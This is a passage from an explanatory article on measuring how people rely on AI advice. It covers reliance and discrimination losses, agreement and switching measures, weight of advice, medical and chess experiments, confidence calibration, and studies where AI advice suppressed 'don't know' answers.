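| Mixed editor | 16 of 25 | 13 of 16 | 2 of 9 | 4 points | 6 points |
| Undiscerning editor | 20 of 25 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0 points | 10 points |

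*Reliance loss* is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. For the mixed editor, it is calculated by comparison with an ideal user who can follow the AI on only 16 of the disagreements. This user would follow it on 16 claims where it is right, keep the editor's answer on the other 9, and get 86 right in total. The ideal is 90, so the reliance loss is 4 points. *Discrimination loss* is the rest of the shortfall, and comes from failing to tell the claims where the AI is right from those where the editor is. The mixed editor got 80 right, 6 fewer than 86, so the discrimination loss is 6 points. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the editor and the AI could add to the score of the better one alone, which is 5 points here.

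The split suggests a different fix for each editor. The reluctant editor might improve if she knew how accurate the AI is. The undiscerning editor already follows it at the ideal rate, so telling her to trust it less would not solve her problem. She needs help recognising which claims she knows more about than the AI does.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by considering the participants' answers, so the experiment had little chance of finding a human-AI pair that beat the AI alone. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants working with the AI did better than either alone,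 but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The original researchers suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this explained little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's estimate from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Deciding first seems to have brought how often they followed the AI closer to the best rate, without helping them recognize when it was wrong.

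These estimates depend on how well researchers can estimate the ideal user's performance. If every case is unique, they can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit on that performance. The upper limit assumes the ideal user is right whenever either the person or the AI was right, which requires more foresight than anyone could have. The lower limit groups similar cases and works out whether to follow the person or the AI in each group. Their main results use the upper limit, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

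The method also assumes that a person picks either her own answer or the AI's. But someone talking to a chatbot may reach a third answer that neither would have found alone, and she could then score higher than the "ideal" user.

Finally, AI advice can change how much information people collect. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that informative advice can make even a perfectly rational person's final decisions worse on average if gathering more information takes effort. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a mild condition, a severe one, or one that treatment would aggravate. The advice can make her confident enough to skip tests that would have improved her choice. They show that this can happen only when there are at least three possible states, as there are here. Their proof establishes that the problem is possible,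 not how common it is. The benchmark therefore has to include what she could have known without the AI, as with the swapped drug figures.

### What experiments find

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine studies that used different scales, they used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Most of the systems studied did not use generative AI, and in more than 95 per cent of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

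An update by the same researchers covers generative AI, such as LLMs and image generators. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Neither result is therefore limited to older systems. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI was stronger than the person, and when the two divided the work between them.

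The gain rests on far more evidence than the loss. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and without outlying experiments the loss shrinks to −0.20. The benchmark is also slightly too strict, because the better of two measured scores partly reflects luck. But smaller experiments reported larger gains, which may mean that studies with disappointing results are missing. The pooled results also include speed and creative quality, so they don't measure judgment alone.

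AI agents carried out the search, read the papers and extracted the figures for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a different company's model check another 30. That model found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the researchers call for larger independent audits.

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback,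 they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. People at work often find out whether they were right, so the laboratory average may be too pessimistic for them.

Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reviews two randomised trials of GPT-4, an LLM from 2023. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 for those with conventional resources only, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). In the other trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients.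 Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) but spent about two minutes longer on each case. Whether the gain justifies the extra time depends on how else they would have used it.

GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher in the diagnosis trial than the physicians with conventional resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026). The physicians who had access to GPT-4 did poorly compared with GPT-4 alone. But this result does not mean that GPT-4 could have replaced the physicians at the bedside, because the cases were written, and someone had already decided what to ask and which findings to record.

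More recent results also vary. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians who received standard LLM advice were 5 points more accurate than those without it, and those who received a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) cites McDuff and colleagues, who found that an LLM improved physicians' diagnoses more than conventional searching did, and Brodeur and colleagues, who found that an LLM optimised for reasoning beat physicians on several tests, some with real emergency cases. If models improve faster than people learn to work with them, assisted doctors could keep getting better and still fall further behind the AI alone.

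A study can test all three arrangements on the same cases, but the order then matters. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then, on the same day, diagnosed them again with an LLM's suggestions. In such a design, part of any improvement could come from looking at each case twice.

### Decisions without a known right answer

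All these scores require someone to know the right answer. When nobody does, researchers have to use substitutes.

Later outcomes are the most direct measure of a decision's quality. A bank, for example, can check whether its borrowers repaid their loans. But it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it can't count all its mistakes. Outcomes also depend on luck, and they may take years to arrive, by which time people may be using a different AI system.

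A quicker method is to have a panel of experts judge each decision or write a marking scheme, as in the trials with doctors. But experts disagree. If three of five recommend surgery, a study that counts surgery as the right answer will mark a patient wrong for agreeing with the other two. Giving each option credit in proportion to its support would be fairer, although the majority can still be mistaken. Experts may also judge advice differently when they know it came from an AI. For this reason, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) compared blinded with unblinded ratings of LLM answers to medical dilemmas in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*. Even blinded experts may prefer an answer because it is well written, and they may share errors with an LLM that learned from the same textbooks.

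Consistency can be measured without knowing the right answers. If someone answers the same yes-or-no question differently on two occasions, and nothing relevant has changed, one of her answers must be wrong. A person who reverses herself on 20 of 100 repeated questions has therefore given at least 20 wrong answers out of 200, and she may have been wrong both times on many of the other questions. High consistency doesn't establish good judgment, because an AI system that always gives the same bad advice would make its users more consistent and less accurate.

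Considered regret is the measure that comes closest to judging a decision by the person's own goals. Researchers ask her whether she would make the same decision again, after she has had time to reflect and has learned how the AI influenced her. They should ask her to answer based only on what she knew at the time, since otherwise a patient who chose the better drug but had bad luck may report regret. Even then, hindsight makes it hard for her to recall how uncertain she was, and people come to terms with their choices, so they may report less regret. It helps to compare people who used the AI with a feature to people who used it without that feature, because luck and hindsight should affect both groups about equally. The comparison would not help if the feature made people more satisfied with whatever they chose, as flattery might.

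## How to measure overreliance

The three editors in the last example each got 80 of 100 claims right with the same AI system, but they did not all rely on it too much. To tell which ones did, a researcher needs to know the answer each editor would have given on her own, the AI's answer, her final answer, and the right answer. Several common measures of reliance leave out at least one of these.

### Agreement, switching and two ratios

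This table sorts the same invented claims by whether each answer was right.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Reluctant editor | Mixed editor | Undiscerning editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | 2 | 0 |
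| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 3 | 5 |

(An editor could also abandon an answer that she shares with the AI, but none of these three does.)

The mixed editor's final answers match the AI's on 91 claims, so her *agreement rate* is 91 per cent. But she would have matched it on 75 of those claims without seeing its answers. The rate also doesn't measure whether she was right to agree. She switched to the AI's answer on 16 of the 25 claims where they differed. Depending on which 16 she switched on, she could have got as few as 76 or as many as 86 claims right with the same agreement rate.

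The *switch fraction* is the share of answers that a person changes after seeing the advice, here 16 per cent. It leaves out the 75 claims on which the editor and the AI agreed from the start, but it doesn't distinguish her 13 corrections from her 3 new mistakes.

Another measure is the share of wrong advice that ends up in a person's final answers. The AI is wrong on 15 claims, and the mixed editor gives the same wrong final answer on 13 of them, or 87 per cent. However, she had already made 10 of those mistakes by herself. The reluctant editor never gives up a right answer for a wrong one but still scores 67 per cent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ten of them judged reliance by whether the final answer followed right advice and rejected wrong advice.

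Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that count only the cases where the person and the AI start out on different sides:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start wrong switch to advice that is right. The mixed editor does so on 13 of 20 claims, or 65 per cent.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who start right resist advice that is wrong. She does so on 2 of 5 claims, or 40 per cent.

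| Measure | Reluctant editor | Mixed editor | Undiscerning editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Switch fraction | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Wrong advice in final answers | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Right final answers | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The two ratios also explain why all three editors have the same score. Advice helps the mixed editor on 13 of 20 claims (65 per cent) and harms her on 3 of 5 (60 per cent), for a net gain of 10. The reluctant editor gains 10 and loses none, and the undiscerning editor gains 15 and loses 5. Researchers need to report both ratios, because a person can get perfect self-reliance by ignoring all advice, or perfect AI reliance by following all of it.

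Both ratios use hindsight, so a low ratio doesn't prove bad judgment. The 5 claims that the editor knew better than the AI were about her home town, so she had a reason to trust herself on them. If nothing had distinguished them from the rest of the 25 disagreements, her best policy would have been to follow the AI every time. She would then have got 85 claims right, with a relative self-reliance of zero.

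The ratios can also rest on very few cases. Resisting wrong advice one more time would raise the mixed editor's self-reliance from 40 to 60 per cent. Researchers can get more cases by planting wrong advice, but participants may then notice that the AI is unreliable and become warier than they would be with a real one. People also sometimes change an answer just because they look at the question again. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people could revise an earlier answer after seeing the advice. A group that answered twice without AI would show how many of the switches happen anyway.

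### Advice in numbers and in prose

When the advice is a number, people can move part of the way towards it. *Weight of advice* is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A participant who first estimates that two cities are 400 km apart, sees an estimate of 600 km and settles on 500 km gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and copying it gives a weight of 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who moves from 400 to 420 km after seeing 410 km gets a weight of 2.

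Whether a weight of 0.5 is too high depends on how accurate the two estimates tend to be. Suppose both are unbiased and have independent errors, with variance σ₁² for the person and σ₂² for the AI. If she gives the AI a weight of w, her final error has variance (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂², which is lowest when w = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). If her errors have a standard deviation of 100 km and the AI's 50 km, the best weight is 0.8. Her final error would then have a standard deviation of about 45 km, compared with 50 km if she copied the AI and 56 km if she weighted the two estimates equally.

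The average weight in a group can also mislead. If half the participants copy the advice and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, even though nobody moved partway toward the advice.

Chatbots usually reply in free text rather than with a number or label. For writing tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's own draft with the final text, for instance by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. They also suggest comparing the texts sentence by sentence and tracking how a user's position changes over a conversation. These methods share the weakness of the agreement rate, because they measure how much of the AI's text people adopt but not how carefully they check it. For example, a writer may keep 90 per cent of a good draft after reading every word.

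For questions without a right answer, one proposal is to define overreliance as relying on an LLM and not achieving what one wanted. But this definition counts bad luck as overreliance, so it works better for groups than for individuals.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided the need for a first answer by comparing people who had a chatbot with people who did not. In three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a problem of this kind, a cup and a saucer cost $11 together, and the cup costs $10 more than the saucer. Many people first think the saucer costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

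In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short, confident explanation. Those with access opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong.

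That 80 per cent is an agreement rate, so it overstates the chatbot's influence. People without the chatbot got 54 per cent of the questions wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer that the chatbot gave. Comparing accuracy between the groups gives better evidence. People were right 45.8 per cent of the time without a chatbot, 71.0 per cent with one that gave the right answer, and 31.5 per cent with one that gave the wrong answer. Right advice therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. These figures include questions on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

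Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Over the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73 per cent of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 20 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7 per cent of the time. These percentages don't measure how much scrutiny people gave the chatbot's answers, so someone who thought hard about its explanation and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. However, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to, which fits the idea that scrutiny matters.

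In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those with no limit. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent when the advice was right and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. The limit made people less accurate overall, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. Consulting the chatbot used up some of the 30 seconds, and a question was scored as wrong if time ran out, so the scoring may also explain part of the drop.

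In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for participants who got neither the rewards nor the feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot. Since the same people received both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

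### How accurate the AI has to be

The results of the first experiment make it possible to estimate how often an AI must be right before people are better off with it. Suppose that right advice always adds 25 points to people's accuracy and wrong advice always takes away 15. If the AI is right with probability p, access to it changes accuracy by 25p − 15(1 − p) points on average. This is zero when p is 15/40, so people gain on average once the AI is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. (The unrounded figures give 36 per cent.)

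Current AI systems do far better than that on questions like these. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would get 69 per cent of the questions right. That is 23 points better than working alone. It is also 26 points worse than the chatbot, mainly because people so often didn't consult it. Underreliance would then reduce accuracy more than overreliance, even though the experiment made headlines for overreliance.

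But the calculation assumes that people react to right and wrong advice in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, and the third experiment gives reason to doubt that their reactions are so stable:

| | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gain | Loss | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 25.2 | 14.3 | 36% |
| Third experiment, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 | 31% |
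| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 | 53% |

With incentives and feedback, people did much better on their own, so they had less to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice. The break-even point rose from 31 to 53 per cent even though they resisted wrong advice more often. A study that counted only how often people rejected wrong advice would miss this rise. However, the no-AI figures in the third experiment come from a single question per person, so both of its break-even points are rough, and the difference in losses could be due to chance.

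The chatbot in these experiments was wrong about half the time, and people may also react differently to an AI that is usually right. After a month of good answers, someone may consult it more often, which would increase both the gain and the loss and hardly move the break-even point. If she also stops checking its answers, the loss grows faster than the gain. If she copies every answer, she becomes exactly as accurate as the AI, so she benefits only if it is more accurate than she is on her own. The break-even point would then be 46 per cent for the people in the first experiment, but 95 per cent for an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time.

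An AI's errors do more damage when people would have been right without it. Here the chatbot made the mistakes that people tend to make themselves. If the questions it gets wrong matter five times as much as the others, the break-even point rises from 37.5 to 75 per cent, where the gain, 25p, equals the loss, 75(1 − p).

### Why people check less

Checking an AI's work takes effort, and people have less reason to check when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 resumes. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, according to Ethan Mollick (quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, 2024), and the data came from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 99, 85 or 75 per cent of the time, and they knew how accurate it was.

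HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* reports that recruiters using an AI that was 75 per cent accurate did better than those using one that was 85 per cent accurate. Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent more time on each application and learned where it was weak, while those with the more accurate AI worked faster and left more of the decisions to it.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented figures, that the weaker AI makes 25 mistakes in every 100 cases and its recruiters catch 15 of them, while the better AI makes 15 mistakes and its recruiters catch only 3. If the recruiters never overrule the AI when it is right, the first group gets 90 cases right and the second 88. The weaker AI would lose this advantage if the better one improved enough, since an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time beats both groups even if nobody checks it. Dell’Acqua does not recommend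 giving people worse AI. The recruiters in the study knew in advance how accurate their AI was, whereas someone using a general-purpose chatbot has to guess, and may relax too early or too late.

Even a perfectly rational doctor, not just a lazy one, can skip useful tests after AI advice, as an example by Chen and colleagues shows. Of the doctor's patients, 30 per cent have a mild condition, 10 per cent a severe one, and 60 per cent one that treatment would aggravate. Treatment is worth 1 point for a mild case, 3 for a severe case and −3 for a case it would aggravate. No treatment is worth 0.

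Without AI, the doctor does as much testing as is worthwhile. Her decisions are then worth an average of 0.364 points per patient, minus 0.244 for testing, which leaves 0.120. Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. She treats those patients, which is worth an average of 0.300 points across all patients (10 per cent of 3). When the AI classifies a case as not severe, she stops testing and does not treat.

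The chance of finding a severe case was the main reason to test the patients. With those cases gone, a test can at best find a mild case, which is worth only 1 point, so testing is no longer worth the effort. All the mild cases therefore go untreated, and the quality of her decisions falls by 17.6 per cent, from 0.364 to 0.300. She is still better off because she saves all the effort of testing, but that saving doesn't help her patients, who are worse off on average.

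AI advice cannot leave a rational person deciding with less information when there are only two possible states, such as a patient either having an infection or not. The doctor's belief is then just the probability of infection. In a simple case, she tests while that probability is between two thresholds, say 20 and 80 per cent, and stops when it reaches either one. Suppose she starts at 50 per cent. If the AI's advice moves her to 60 per cent, she still tests until she reaches 20 or 80, so she ends up as sure as she would have been without the advice. If the advice moves her to 90 per cent, she stops at once, but she is already surer than the tests would have made her.

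The proof uses a function G(p), the average quality of her final decision when she starts from belief p and tests as much as is worth her while. Chen and colleagues show that with two states G is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Advice moves her belief up or down, but if she is rational, her belief after the advice is p on average. Jensen's inequality then implies that the average of G after the advice is at least G(p).

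Describing a belief about three states takes two numbers, so advice can change the doctor's belief in a direction that testing would not have. In the treatment example, the AI rules out severe disease but doesn't help her judge whether a patient's condition is mild or one that treatment would aggravate. The odds between those two stay at 1 to 2. Testing would have given her some information about this, but after the advice she no longer has a reason to test.

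The guarantee for two states covers only people who know how reliable the AI is and draw the right conclusions from its advice. Someone who trusts it too much can be worse off even with two states. Where the guarantee fails, the harm can still be small. In another of the paper's examples, advice shifts a hospital's attention from three serious categories of patient to a routine one, and the quality of decisions falls by only 0.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues also prove that wherever advice can be harmful, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it, so a small upgrade to an AI can worsen decisions even if a larger one would improve them.

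They recommend recording what people look up, test and verify after they receive advice, as well as what they decide. For chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking which sources users click on and what follow-up questions they ask. People should check a more reliable source less, so less checking is a sign of overreliance only if they also miss mistakes that a reasonable amount of checking would have caught. A study therefore needs both a record of checking and some cases where the advice is wrong.

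### Decisions after the advice

The reliance ratios cover only the decision the advice was about, but advice can also affect the decisions that come next. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to titled masters. In some games, an AI showed the player the best move at critical moments. In others, it only signalled that the moment was critical. In the rest, players had no help.

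Players who saw the best move played better at the critical moment but worse in the moves that followed, making more mistakes and taking longer to decide. Players who received only the alert improved less at the critical moment, but they also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help led to better results than no AI. For expert players, the alerts provided more than 70 per cent of the benefit of the explicit moves. Weaker players benefited less from the alerts.

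Nobody in this experiment overrelied in the usual sense, because the moves were very good and players were right to follow them. A researcher who computed only the two ratios would have found nothing wrong. Poulidis and colleagues think that the explicit moves disrupted players' train of thought and reduced their effort. Another possible reason is that a very strong move can lead to a position that the player would never have chosen and doesn't understand. Explaining the plan behind the move might help players understand the position, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the disruption or the loss of effort. Both effects appear within a single game, so they differ from a lasting loss of skill.

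### Testing remedies

A remedy for overreliance should help people resist wrong advice without making them reject too much right advice. A warning that made the mixed editor ignore the AI completely would raise her relative self-reliance from 40 to 100 per cent, but lower her right answers from 80 to 70.

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves before they can accept its advice, for example by giving their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis's review lists it among the methods that improved people's reliance, along with giving people a second opinion. The review lists no effect for explanations that used examples or pointed to important features of a case, or for displaying the AI's uncertainty. This tally covers a small number of studies. Most of them tested novices, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, so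 it is a weak guide to what would help a doctor or a lawyer.

A remedy can improve how often people follow the AI without improving their ability to tell when it is wrong, as deciding first did in the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. People who only follow advice less often will avoid some of the AI's mistakes but also miss some of its corrections. To show that cognitive forcing does more than make people follow advice less often, a study has to report both ratios, or the two kinds of loss that Guo and colleagues separate.

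Another idea is to show people the evidence behind an AI's answer so they can judge the answer for themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight AI verdicts, half of them wrong, on factual claims. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of how certain the AI was, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. All three groups could open two documents the AI had used. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

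People used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. But 83 per cent of people without an explanation opened both documents for every claim, compared with little more than half of those with one. So explanations partly replaced checking without measurably increasing overreliance.

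The experiment cannot show how much the documents helped, because it had no group without them. "Do more research" was also an easy choice, since participants did not have to do the research. They chose it for 27 per cent of the correct verdicts. Someone who did that at work would spend a lot of time confirming things that were already right.

The documents seem to have attracted more attention than links usually do. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to sources only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. Having the documents on the same screen probably helped, as did the setting, since assessing claims was the participants' whole task and they had up to five minutes for each. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question between meetings has neither the time nor the instruction to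 check, so a test of evidence display for such users would have to include that time pressure.

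## How to measure false confidence and flattery

How sure people are of an answer affects whether they check it or act on it at once. Suppose two people wrongly believe a mushroom is edible. One is 55 per cent sure and leaves it alone, while the other is 95 per cent sure and eats it. A study that recorded only their answers would find no difference between them, so studies need to measure confidence separately.

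### Confidence ratings and calibration curves

The simplest tool is to ask people, after each answer, how likely it is to be right. A calibration curve groups these answers by stated confidence and plots the share in each group that is right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers she is 80 per cent sure of are right. In this invented example, a reader judges 100 claims alone and 100 similar claims with AI summaries:

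| Stated confidence | Answers alone | Right alone | Answers with AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 30 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 60 | 45 |
| All answers | 100 | 71 | 100 | 71 |

She gets 71 right with or without the summaries. Her average confidence is 71 per cent without them and 84 per cent with them, so she is overconfident by 13 points when she has them. The table also shows that the problem lies in the 60 answers she is 90 per cent sure of. Only 75 per cent of these are right, and they are the ones she is least likely to check.

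Good calibration is not enough. If she said "71 per cent" every time, she would be perfectly calibrated but could not use her ratings to decide which answers to check. Her Brier score would be 0.206, which is worse than the 0.193 she gets with varied ratings when working alone.

Calibration curves need a lot of data. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time will still get seven or fewer out of ten questions right about 7 per cent of the time. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions even without AI, so a study needs a group that answers the same questions unaided.

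Many studies measure confidence in words instead of percentages. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 claims as true or false and say whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. Participants could then ask for advice and revise both ratings, which shows how each person's confidence changed. The researchers scored the three levels as 0, 1 and 2, with a minus sign for wrong answers. This score is easy to read, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. Someone who thinks she is right with probability q and reports confidence c expects a score of c(2q − 1), so she does best by claiming to be very sure whenever q is above one half. The ratings also can't show whether "somewhat sure" was too sure, because nobody knows what percentage it stands for.

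### Paying people to admit ignorance

People lose nothing by overstating their confidence on a questionnaire. Instead, researchers can pay people according to their answers and let them choose "don't know". If a right answer earns g, a wrong one costs l, and "don't know" earns nothing, an answer that is right with probability p earns gp − l(1 − p) on average. People should therefore answer only if p is above l/(g + l). This threshold is 50 per cent when gains and losses are equal, and 75 per cent when a mistake costs three times what a right answer earns. If mistakes cost nothing, people should always guess.

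*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that used this option, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so if people with the AI declined to answer less often, good advice could not be the reason.

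In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded replies. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent and people who could consult it declined 3 per cent. In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

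| Experiment | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

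With no money at stake, people answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Those with AI answered more questions and still got fewer right, so the AI's replies must have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. The results were similar in the fifth experiment, where the AI's replies appeared automatically.

Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake. The two results explain why accounts of the paper differ. Its abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the result with money at stake. Capraro told IBM that it rose by a factor of 2.5, which fits the result with no money at stake.

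With no AI and no money at stake, average confidence was 2 points above the percentage of right answers, compared with 66 points above with AI. Participants didn't rate their confidence as a probability, so these gaps are approximate, but the scale's wording is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Shaw and Nave also found that people became more confident when they consulted a chatbot that was wrong.

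Money made people more careful. They asked for advice on about 4.5 to 5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 to 5.4, and their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments. In the last two, money also led people with AI to answer "don't know" about 6 points more often. The researchers had predicted that having AI would weaken this effect of money on "don't know" answers, but they found no evidence that it did.

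The payoffs measure the cost of false confidence. In the fifth experiment, when money was at stake, people without AI lost an average of 0.65 cents per question and people with AI lost 6.4 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing, so both groups answered too often, and AI increased the average loss about tenfold.

Asking people to rate their confidence may have changed how they answered. Among participants with no AI and no money at stake, 17 per cent of answers were "don't know" in the experiment with confidence ratings, compared with 32 to 44 per cent in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that being asked for a rating encouraged people to guess. A study that needs to measure both confidence and how often people answer "don't know" could use a separate group for each.

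These experiments can't show how overconfident AI makes people in ordinary use. Participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who expected it to be right about 75 per cent of the time, perhaps from experience with better systems, had good reason to answer with 75 per cent confidence. On a fair sample of film questions, she might have been well calibrated. When the researchers tried the same questions on three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The results therefore describe what happens when an AI fails unexpectedly. Nobody has yet tested whether "don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

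The advice was also not quite as bad as intended. Two of the 18 recorded replies, that a turtle is green and that the team's uniform is white with blue trim, at least partly match answers the researchers accepted as right. Someone who copied every reply could have scored up to 11 per cent, so people with AI may have copied some of their right answers too.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a person and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49 per cent of questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right 49 times out of 58, which justifies about 84 per cent confidence. But if the AI has reproduced the person's reasoning, its agreement adds no evidence, and her confidence should stay at 70 per cent. *Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating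 overlapping evidence as independent.

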